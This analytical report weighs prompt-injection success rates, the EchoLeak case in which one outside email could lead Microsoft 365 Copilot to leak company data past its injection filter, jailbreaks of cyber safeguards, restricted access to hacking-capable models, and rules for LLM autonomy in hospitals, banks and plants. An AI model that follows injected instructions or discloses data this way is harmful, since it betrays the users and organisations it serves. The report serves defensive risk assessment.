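OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an attack success rate of 20.0% within 15 tries on the July version. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes that model, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, as significantly more robust to prompt injection. According to Cross's *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026), OpenAI reported that the related GPT-6 Sol was 99.99% robust to direct attacks and 97.13% robust to attacks in outside content. That makes attacks in outside content nearly 300 times as likely to succeed as direct ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the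 previous generation. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of about 2.9% on attacks in outside content comes from a different test, so it does not show whether the model is better or worse than Fable 5.1.

Results can also vary widely between settings. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it controlled a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%. A company that relied on the coding result would have greatly underestimated the risk of letting the model operate a web browser.

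### Why 1% may be too high

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, since the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
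|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 26% | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

Cutting the success rate of attacks tenfold lets the deployer withstand about ten times as many attempts at the same risk. This is a real gain, but an attacker can make extra attempts with very little effort.

### When attempts are not independent

Real attack attempts often aren't independent, because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's July tests, an automated attacker had 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of its attempts against Opus 5 succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, the attacker should have succeeded at least once in about 27 scenarios, but it did so in only 13.

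The computer-use test was even more uneven. About 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios. The average success rate of 0.54% doesn't match any scenario, since the rate was about 7.5% in that one and zero in the other 13. A deployer needs to know which scenario its own task resembles.

Repeated attempts also bring diminishing returns if the attacker has already used the best ideas. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%.

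Attempts can also depend on one another in ways that help the attacker. An attacker who learns from each failure has a better chance on the next try. They can practise on the same model through their own account, unseen by the victim, and send only the version that works. If they send one email to a thousand agents with the same model and settings, the outcomes will tend to be similar. Most such emails might fail everywhere, but one that works could compromise hundreds of agents at once.

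### Rate limits and detection

A deployer can reduce the number of attempts an attacker gets. Natanzi and Tang recommend limiting queries and detecting unusual activity to counter attackers who keep adapting. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, stopping an attacker after ten attempts instead of 100 lowers the chance that at least one succeeds from 63% to about 10%.

Detection can help even without a fixed limit on attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the security team notices 20% of the failures and blocks the attacker for good. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is then 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.20), or about 5%. If the team notices half of the failures, the chance falls to about 2%. But if a blocked attacker can return under a new name, the chance of at least one success across ten names is about 39% with 20% detection.

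These controls work best when attempts come from one visible source. The shop can limit the number of messages from a customer, but it has to accept courier reports about thousands of parcels. It could instead limit how many refunds the agent pays in an hour. This gives someone time to notice an attack before the losses grow, although it doesn't make the attack less likely to work. Neither limit helps much if a single successful attack can disclose the whole database.

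### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider with no account could send an employee one email. If Copilot later used that email to answer an ordinary question, it could disclose confidential company data to the outsider without the employee clicking anything. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for detecting prompt injection and several other safeguards. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes this as the first known case in which prompt injection could extract real data from an AI system in production.

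Aim Security reported the flaw privately, and Microsoft fully fixed it in its own service in May, before the public announcement on 11 June. Customers did not have to install anything. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Microsoft rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database rated it at 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer.

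Customers depended on the provider to find the fault and to fix it, and the fix took about four months after the discovery. But they could decide what Copilot could read. A company that had kept its payroll files out of Copilot's reach could not have lost them this way, even though the filter failed. Reddy and Gujral recommend least privilege, several layers of defence, continuous testing and a strict separation between outside messages and internal documents. Microsoft reportedly added options that stop Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Copilot is safer with these restrictions, but it may miss something useful in a supplier's email.

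Such a leak can also be hard to detect. Researchers demonstrated a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature in which the data left through OpenAI's servers, so the victim's employer might have found no trace on its own computers. OpenAI fixed that flaw in August 2025, and it too had no publicly known victims.

Prompt injection has few known victims, which is some evidence that it has so far been more dangerous in tests than in practice. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a nonprofit that ranks software security risks, still puts it first among the risks to LLM applications. Attackers may have easier methods at present, and the count of known victims misses successful attacks that leave no sign.

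### Steady progress or a guarantee

Providers have a good case that training and filters work. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, the success rate of Anthropic's automated attacker in coding fell from 7.03% to 0.56%, and the probes reduced it to 0.18%. In a test with 129 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without safeguards and none with the full set. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* contrasts this with OpenAI's admission the previous December that nobody may ever fully solve the problem. Providers can also fairly say that no security measure is perfect, and that companies give employees email even though some will fall for a fraudulent message.

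Progress has been uneven, however. In the same browser test without safeguards, Anthropic's Mythos 5 failed 29.7% of the time, even though it had been slightly more robust than Opus 5 in coding. More training data may not always help. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection may repeat the same attack many times.

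Even after a perfect score, the true success rate of attacks may be above zero. If *n* independent attempts all fail, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/*n*. For the 1,290 browser attempts, that limit is roughly 0.23%, or somewhat higher if attempts at the same scenario resemble one another. It applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

*The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes two tests of the automatic safety mode of Anthropic's coding agent. An outside firm commissioned by Anthropic ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. The researcher Johann Rehberger then designed a targeted attack, which succeeded in roughly 60% to 80% of a small number of runs. The firm's result could be accurate for its 72 scenarios and still be almost no help in predicting whether his attack would succeed. PromptArmor makes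 a similar point about another model. It claims that its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark whose attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in finding them.

Simon Willison, who has criticised weak defences for years, accepts that training seems to make attacks much harder. He still advises against using an LLM in production where prompt injection could cause irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts do not guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail. His advice is sensible, because the shop can tolerate a small rate of wrong refunds if it has capped their size, just as it tolerates some shoplifting, but a hospital cannot take back a patient's records after a stranger has copied them.

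### What result would settle it for a deployer

A deployer can start by working out what rate of successful attacks it could afford. Suppose the shop receives 1,000 hostile texts a year and caps refunds at £50. If 1% of the texts succeeded, it would lose at most about £500 a year. Published results suggest that the best models could already keep the rate that low, so the shop would only need to confirm this with its own tools and instructions.

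Suppose a hospital also receives 1,000 hostile texts a year, but will accept no more than one large leak of records in a century. It needs fewer than one in 100,000 attacks to succeed. To show that by testing, the hospital would need to see about 300,000 attacks in a row fail against its own system, more than participants attempted against all 13 models in the 2026 competition. The testers would also have to know the defences, adapt after each failure and have a good reason to win. The hospital would need to repeat much of this work whenever the provider changed the model.

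Gray Swan's latest contest comes closer to this than most tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a three-week public competition with large prizes for attacks on agents as companies deploy them. Reflection, which published the report, is one of the contest's sponsors. If skilled attackers failed in such contests year after year, including on systems like the deployer's own, that would be a reasonable case for giving the model wider permissions in work where mistakes can be reversed. One repeatable success against the hospital's own setup would be enough to rule out relying on the model to protect its records.

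## Does restricting access keep dangerous capabilities from attackers?

An attacker who can't trick the hospital's own model may still use a different model to look for flaws in the hospital's software. Anthropic and OpenAI try to prevent this by giving their strongest cyber capabilities only to verified users. Other developers will eventually release similar models, so the main benefit of the restriction is that it gives defenders time to repair their systems. How useful it is depends on how long a restricted model stays ahead of open-weight ones, and on how often attackers get round the restriction and how many flaws defenders repair during that time.

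### How far open-weight models lag in cyber skills

The leading open-weight models are roughly four to seven months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) made that estimate in July 2026 by pairing open and closed models with similar results and comparing their release dates. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from those a data analyst might manage to those that require a security expert. The other is a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

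The research institute Epoch AI instead combines many cyber tests into one index. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on that index, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. GPT-5.4 scored 157, GPT-5.5 scored 162, and the newest closed models scored 171. In December, AISI added a comparison on three new simulated networks with stronger security, reported in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

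| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Months between releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 |
| AISI, simulated network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 |
| Epoch AI, combined index | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Between GPT-5.4, March 2026, and GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 4 to 5 |
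| AISI, new simulated networks | Kimi K3.1 Pro, weights in November 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | About 5 |

Epoch AI puts the lag at six to seven months because it counts back from October, when it made the comparison, rather than from GLM-5.3's release. Some of its scores are based on only a few tests. AISI found a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed, but AISI's December results suggest it has since held fairly steady.

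AISI gives its network tests less weight than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. A model may also stop halfway through a network because it can't sustain a long plan, even if it has the necessary cyber skills. The networks in the July tests had no active defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a bank's well-defended network. Still, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, separately found that GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 have similar cyber skills, which supports the four-month figure.

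The lag varies between skills. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but 54.4% on a test of exploiting them, against 78.0% for Mythos 5 (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). An attacker with GLM-5.3 could therefore find many flaws but would need more skill of their own to exploit them. The lag also varies between models. The British and American institutes jointly tested the earlier Kimi K3 and found it significantly below the newest closed models (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

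Estimates of general ability tend to give a shorter lag. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months since January. A security team that planned around these figures would probably expect attackers to catch up sooner than they do.

A model that is a few months ahead can be much more capable. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, a model four to seven months ahead could handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. Newer models have since exceeded that projection, so the difference may be larger.

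Restricting access to a model gives defenders, at most, the time until a comparable model is available for attackers to download and run. They may get less time, because attackers may bypass the restriction or use a slightly weaker closed model that anyone can pay to use.

### How often the restrictions fail

AISI tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards before the model's release and, after six hours of expert work, found a jailbreak that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version. OpenAI ran separate tests with outside experts and reports that the final version blocked every serious, verified jailbreak from those tests.

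This shows that skilled people could get past an early version of the safeguards, but not how often criminals do so. Even after a jailbreak, OpenAI can still notice the misuse and close the account. It can also fix a weakness for all users of a hosted model at once, which nobody can do for an open-weight model.

Hosted models seem much harder to misuse. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but never worked on Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. A determined attacker would also try more than simple techniques, so the result is good evidence that hosted safeguards stop careless attackers but little evidence about whether they stop experts.

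Identity checks fail in a different way. Fortune reported that the outsiders who reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it still had access about two weeks later. The restriction gave defenders no extra time against that group. A criminal gang with the same access would have had good reason to keep it secret.

One known failure among the roughly 50 organisations that first had access does not give a reliable failure rate. The count excludes any intrusions that nobody noticed, and both companies have since given many more users access and tightened their login rules.

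### What defenders repaired in the time gained

Anthropic's selected partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. These discoveries protect people only once the flaws are repaired, and repair figures from autumn 2026 vary greatly between organisations.

Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026). Microsoft credits language models for the volume. A rich company with a large repair team can evidently use AI to work much faster. Microsoft was one of Anthropic's first partners for Mythos Preview, but the October figure doesn't show how many of the flaws Microsoft found with a restricted model, or how many it would have missed with a public one.

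The repair rate is much lower, about 4%, in Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). VulnCheck's review was critical of the project, and maintainers may have repaired some flaws that the ledger doesn't yet mark as fixed. But even if the true number of fixes were five times as high, about four in five flaws would remain open. So restricted access has uncovered flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

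The industry had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, and that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. Because the total doubled, the number of exploited flaws also doubled, to about 1,400. This weakens the argument supporters of restricted access might make that the steady share is a sign attackers are not yet benefiting. The share may also rise, since attackers have had little time to exploit flaws recorded in the autumn. Neither number shows which model anybody used, so both are weak evidence for or against restricting access.

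People also disagree about what the surge means. After a wave of critical disclosures in October strained incident responders, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, took the strain as a sign that more people were working on repairs, but expected the rise in recorded flaws to take a long time to level off.

Publishing a security fix can help attackers, because it shows them where the flaw is before most users have installed the update. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested this with GLM-5.3 in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*. The model produced a working attack on each of six recent Firefox releases for about $1,000 per release, and its fastest success took 12 hours. The whole Firefox experiment, including preparation, cost more than $100,000, and similar spending on Google's Chrome produced no successful attack. The attacks on the newest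 Firefox releases also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, fixed in late October.

Counting repairs therefore overstates how well defenders have used their time. A flaw remains useful to attackers until users install the update, and an attacker with an open-weight model may need less than two days to exploit it. Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. A hospital that has to test each update on its medical equipment would probably take much longer to install one.

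### Putting the parts together

Suppose a restricted AI model can find 1,000 serious flaws, and defenders with access repair a share *r* of the remaining ones each month. If attackers get equally capable tools after *L* months, defenders will have repaired 1,000 × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*L*) flaws by then.

The restriction also does harm, because it keeps out some honest defenders. Suppose that attackers with weaker tools exploit 20 flaws a month that those defenders would have repaired if they had been able to use the model. The net benefit, counted in flaws, is then:

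1,000 × (1 − (1 − *r*)^*L*) − 20 × *L*

| Share of remaining flaws repaired each month | 3-month lag | 5-month lag | 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −30 | −51 | −72 |
| 5% | 83 | 126 | 162 |
| 20% | 428 | 572 | 650 |

If defenders repair only 1% of flaws a month, the restriction does more harm than good, and a longer lag makes it worse. The repairs bring a benefit of about ten flaws a month, while keeping people out brings a loss of 20. At a repair rate of 5% a month, extending the lag from five months to seven increases the benefit by 36 flaws. Raising the rate from 5% to 20% while keeping the lag at five months increases it by 446. A provider that wants its restriction to protect people may therefore do more good by paying for repairs than by trying to extend its lead.

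These benefits shrink if attackers gain access anyway or if repairs are slow to reach users. In the middle case, with a 5% repair rate and a five-month lag, a 30% chance that the attackers who matter gain access immediately reduces the expected benefit from 126 to 58. If no attackers gain access but each repair takes a month to reach users, the expected benefit falls to 85.

The model overstates the benefit of restriction by assuming that attackers would otherwise have exploited every flaw that defenders repaired. In reality, attackers exploit a small minority of flaws. If they would have exploited only one in ten, restriction would do net harm in every case in the table, even with a 20% repair rate. But the harm from keeping defenders out is just as uncertain. If it were two flaws a month instead of 20, restriction would again do more good than harm in most of the cases.

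Repair rates probably vary too much for any single row to fit everyone. If Anthropic had sent all the reports in its ledger in April, the 4% fixed by November would mean maintainers fixed about 0.6% a month. The rate would be higher if some reports went out later, but it could still be close to the 1% case. Microsoft may be closer to the 20% case, although nobody can calculate its rate without knowing how many flaws remain. The same restriction could therefore help Microsoft's customers but do little for people who depend on software that a few volunteers maintain.

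### The best case for restriction

Defenders had Mythos Preview in April. Attackers gained open-weight models at roughly that level between GLM-5.3 in August and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so Anthropic's partners had about four to seven months to work on their most important systems. There is no public evidence that anyone used the restricted model for a serious attack in that time.

Open-weight models also still have limits. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and the model completed only three of them at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. For now, attackers who want a model to manage a long attack unaided have a reason to seek a closed one.

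Even Z.ai accepted part of the argument. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks and gave selected security partners access first. In the simple model, defenders who repair 5% of flaws a month would fix only about 25 of the 1,000 flaws in that time.

Supporters of restriction can also argue that slow repair is a reason to restrict a dangerous model for longer, since releasing it would not make the maintainers any faster. This argument is reasonable for models that nobody can yet match, but it is much weaker once a similar open-weight model is available, because the restriction then mainly affects people who follow the rules.

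### The best case for broad access

Attackers may not need the best model. Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, argues that opportunistic criminals still profit from years-old flaws, and as of September he had seen no increase in attacks on flaws that have no patch yet. If he is right, most victims would gain more from installing old updates than from anything Anthropic withholds. But his argument covers criminals looking for easy money, and a foreign intelligence service targeting a particular hospital might well need a new flaw.

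Some governments seem to expect restriction to fail. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, concludes from a call to action by the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that the alliance no longer thinks anyone can confine these capabilities to well-meaning users. Lawfare agrees with that view. But a delay of several months before attackers gain these capabilities is still useful to an organisation that can finish its most urgent repairs in that time.

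Z.ai's main objection is that restricting access excludes open-source developers and smaller security teams, according to the reporters Baptista and Chen. The company wants these groups, which often have the most flaws to fix, to have access to advanced tools for cyber defence.

Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, thinks this is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't adapt that fast. The repair figures support Papadatos's point about speed, but they also count against relying on restricted access, because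 slow defenders get little done in the extra time it gives them.

Present evidence suggests that restricting access delays attackers by months and most helps organisations that already fix their software quickly. This is a good reason to release an unusually capable model first to the people who maintain important software, but it gives little reason to keep the same limits after open-weight models have caught up.

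### Data that would decide between them

The most useful evidence would be a history of each flaw found with a restricted model, showing when it was discovered, when the maintainer repaired it, when most users had the update and whether anyone exploited it. Researchers could then check whether attacks on the unrepaired flaws increased after GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro became available for download. A sharp increase would suggest that the restriction had been preventing attacks. If the attacks had started months earlier, or never came, the case for restriction would be much weaker.

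Investigators would also need to record which kind of model attackers used. If most used open-weight models, tighter identity checks at Anthropic and OpenAI would achieve little. If most used stolen accounts or jailbreaks on hosted models, better checks and safeguards could prevent many attacks.

The harm to excluded defenders is the hardest part to measure, because providers don't publish what happens to the people they refuse. When a provider has more qualified applicants than it can admit at once, it could choose by lottery who gets access first. Researchers could then compare the two groups' repair times and breaches over the following months. The difference would show how much the people still waiting had lost.

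## Which critical tasks may be handed to an LLM?

Regulators in health care, finance and industrial control generally accept LLMs that give people information, but they are more cautious about LLMs that act on that information. They rely heavily on a person to check the output, though studies suggest that human checkers miss many errors.

### The low-risk rule

The Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That advice is in tension with the opening of their own guide, which notes that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities". Some agents in these sectors might only do routine work, such as booking meeting rooms at a power company, but supporting a critical mission is hardly a low-risk task.

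The agencies' rule allows only low-risk tasks, but their detailed advice also covers riskier ones. They recommend approval by several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and a person's approval as well when the stakes are high. They probably intend the rule as a default until standards improve, and the extra controls for organisations that go beyond it anyway.

Each organisation has to decide what counts as low risk. The agencies suggest rating an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. This is more useful than rating whole jobs, because one job can include actions with very different risks. Discharging a patient involves looking up blood results, writing a summary and prescribing medicines, and a mistake in a prescription can kill someone within hours. But even looking up a blood result involves patient data, so the "non-sensitive" part of the rule, taken literally,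 would exclude agents from most of a hospital's work.

The agencies have good reason for caution, because LLMs often make mistakes that sound right, which is a serious problem in roles that need consistent accuracy. But the people who would otherwise do the work make mistakes too. *Physician- and Large Language Model–Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (Williams et al., 2025) compared summaries of 100 hospital stays. GPT-4's summaries averaged 2.9 errors and the doctors' averaged 1.8, although reviewers rated their overall quality as similar. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the results may be different today. A fair test would compare an LLM's summary with the one a doctor would otherwise write at the end of a long shift.

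### Autonomy that grows with evidence

The agencies also recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation gives an agent more independence as it performs well and less after it fails. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering a similar approach for medicine, which it set out in a discussion paper in August 2026. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, summarises the discussion paper.

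The FDA would rate each function of a product on two scales. The first measures how independently the function acts, from giving information, to telling someone what to do, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The second measures the harm a wrong output could cause. For example, prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

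The product would then go through something like a doctor's training, with benchmark tests in place of board exams and evidence from clinical work in place of supervised practice. A developer might run the product in shadow mode, where nobody acts on its recommendations and researchers compare them with the doctors' decisions. For the riskiest functions, the FDA might expect a randomised trial. Developers would test the finished product instead of the LLM alone, which is sensible because the instructions and search tools around a model affect its answers.

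After release, developers would repeat the benchmarks, clinicians would review samples of real cases, and software would monitor for a decline in performance. In return, the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale.

These are only ideas so far. The FDA's project page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. The FDA received hundreds of comments (Reuter, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers, supports the two scales but wants changes to them (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job (Law360,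 *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*).

The FDA has not settled how to treat AI agents. It asked whether they need extra oversight because they take several steps on their own, use outside tools and leave people fewer chances to review their work, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

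Evidence of an LLM's reliability accumulates quickly only for common tasks. A hospital that wanted to be 95% confident that fewer than one in 10,000 of an assistant's medicine orders contained a serious error would need about 30,000 supervised orders in a row without one. That would take two months for routine orders, at 500 a day, but nearly 290 years for stroke orders, at two a week. A thousand hospitals could together collect enough stroke orders in about 15 weeks, but only if they all used the same product in the same way. A new model version would also make some of the old evidence obsolete.

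Graduated autonomy is therefore much more practical for routine prescriptions than for rare emergencies, where a mistake may do the most harm.

### Health care

American rules depend largely on whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning and disagree with it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from January that does not bind anyone, explains when software for clinicians falls outside the rules for medical devices. The software must meet four conditions:

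- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision without directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Discharge papers and sets of orders from which a clinician chooses can meet these conditions. Software for urgent decisions does not meet them, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. For example, a program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble may fall outside the device rules, but one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours is a device.

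Software that gives recommendations to patients also counts as a device, although the FDA does not enforce its requirements against every such product. An assistant that drafts a discharge summary for a doctor may therefore fall outside the device rules but come under them if it tells the patient which tablets to take.

No medical device on the US market used generative AI in a regulated way this autumn, according to MedTech Dive. This suggests that LLMs in American hospitals are mostly used for work outside device regulation. The FDA's competency tests would not cover that work unless the agency also changed what it counts as a device.

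The guidance does not settle who is liable for a mistake. American courts generally hold doctors and hospitals responsible for negligent care, and a manufacturer may be responsible for a defective product. A doctor who signs an LLM's draft therefore takes on much of the risk for its errors. The guidance also does not require a fallback for software outside the device rules, although US health privacy rules require hospitals to have contingency plans for systems that hold electronic patient data.

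### Finance

Financial regulators in Europe mostly let firms choose which tasks to automate, but hold them responsible for the results. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a bank's management body has ultimate responsibility for managing technology risk, even when a supplier runs the system. In Britain, named senior managers are accountable for their parts of the business and can face penalties if they fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a regulatory breach. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it planned to rely on existing rules like these instead of writing new ones for AI.

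Some tasks come with specific duties. EU rules on algorithmic trading require a firm to test its trading systems, monitor them in real time and be able to cancel all its outstanding orders at once. If an LLM placed trades, the firm would need the same ability to cancel its orders as with any other trading program. The resilience law also requires continuity plans and a plan for leaving any supplier that supports a critical function.

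British firms have used this freedom cautiously, and few of those the Bank of England surveyed expected to let agents trade or start payments soon.

Finance may suit graduated autonomy better than medicine. A bank can cap the size of a payment, sometimes recover a mistaken one, and usually discover the mistake within days. These advantages mostly disappear when an LLM assesses loan applications, since an applicant it wrongly refuses may never learn of the mistake. The EU's AI Act will treat credit scoring as a high-risk use.

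### Industrial control

The firmest limits come from the agencies that advise power stations, waterworks and factories. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) was written by nine agencies from seven countries, including all six that later wrote the guide to agents. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment, such as valves and turbines.

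The agencies advise that LLMs "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in these systems. An LLM may invent a plausible answer or respond too slowly for equipment with strict timing requirements. According to the agencies, smaller predictive models typically work near the machines, for example to spot early signs of a fault, while LLMs work in the business network on data exported from the plant. An LLM might help to plan maintenance but would not decide when to shut down a boiler.

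The agencies do not rule out all control by AI, but they advise operators to limit active control without a person involved and warn that a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. If AI changes the control logic, operators should add safety thresholds and points where a person can intervene.

The advice on fallback is more detailed here than for the other two sectors. Every process that uses AI should be able to return to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must become before they switch. They should also train staff to check its output in other ways, such as with a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Otherwise, staff who rely on the AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

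CISA and its partners write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, meaning the prevention of physical harm. They do not say which human, so a plant's operator has to assign that responsibility. Their principles are voluntary, but existing safety laws still apply to the plant.

Plants have an advantage in keeping a fallback, because many ran for decades without AI and still have the equipment to do so. A hospital that stops training junior doctors to write discharge summaries could lose its fallback without deciding to.

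### What human approval catches

The FDA has warned that clinicians may rely too much on software, especially when short of time, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. Researchers call this tendency automation bias, and several experiments have measured it.

The experiment closest to discharge summaries tested doctors' replies to patients. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) asked 20 primary care doctors to answer simulated messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged.

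Training doctors to use AI does not fully prevent wrong LLM advice from misleading them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of AI training. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from an LLM. Those whose advice was always correct scored 84.9%, while those given wrong advice in three cases scored 73.3%.

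Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study, *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from about 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced radiologists from 82% to 46%.

These were small experiments without real patients, and two tested diagnosis rather than checking a summary. A doctor who has treated a patient for a week may notice mistakes that a participant in a simulation would miss. But the experiments showed participants far more errors than a good assistant would make, and reviewers probably pay less attention when nearly every draft is correct.

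Suppose a large hospital group produces 2,000 drafts a day, 1% of which contain a serious error. If doctors catch 70% of these 20 errors, they miss six a day, or about 2,200 a year. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Change to the example | Serious errors that get through each day |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Doctors catch a third of the errors, as in the study of patient messages | 13 |
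| Doctors catch 90% | 2 |
| Only 0.1% of drafts contain a serious error | 0.6 |
| Software catches half of the errors before a doctor sees them | 3 |
| A second doctor independently checks every draft and catches 70% | 1.8 |

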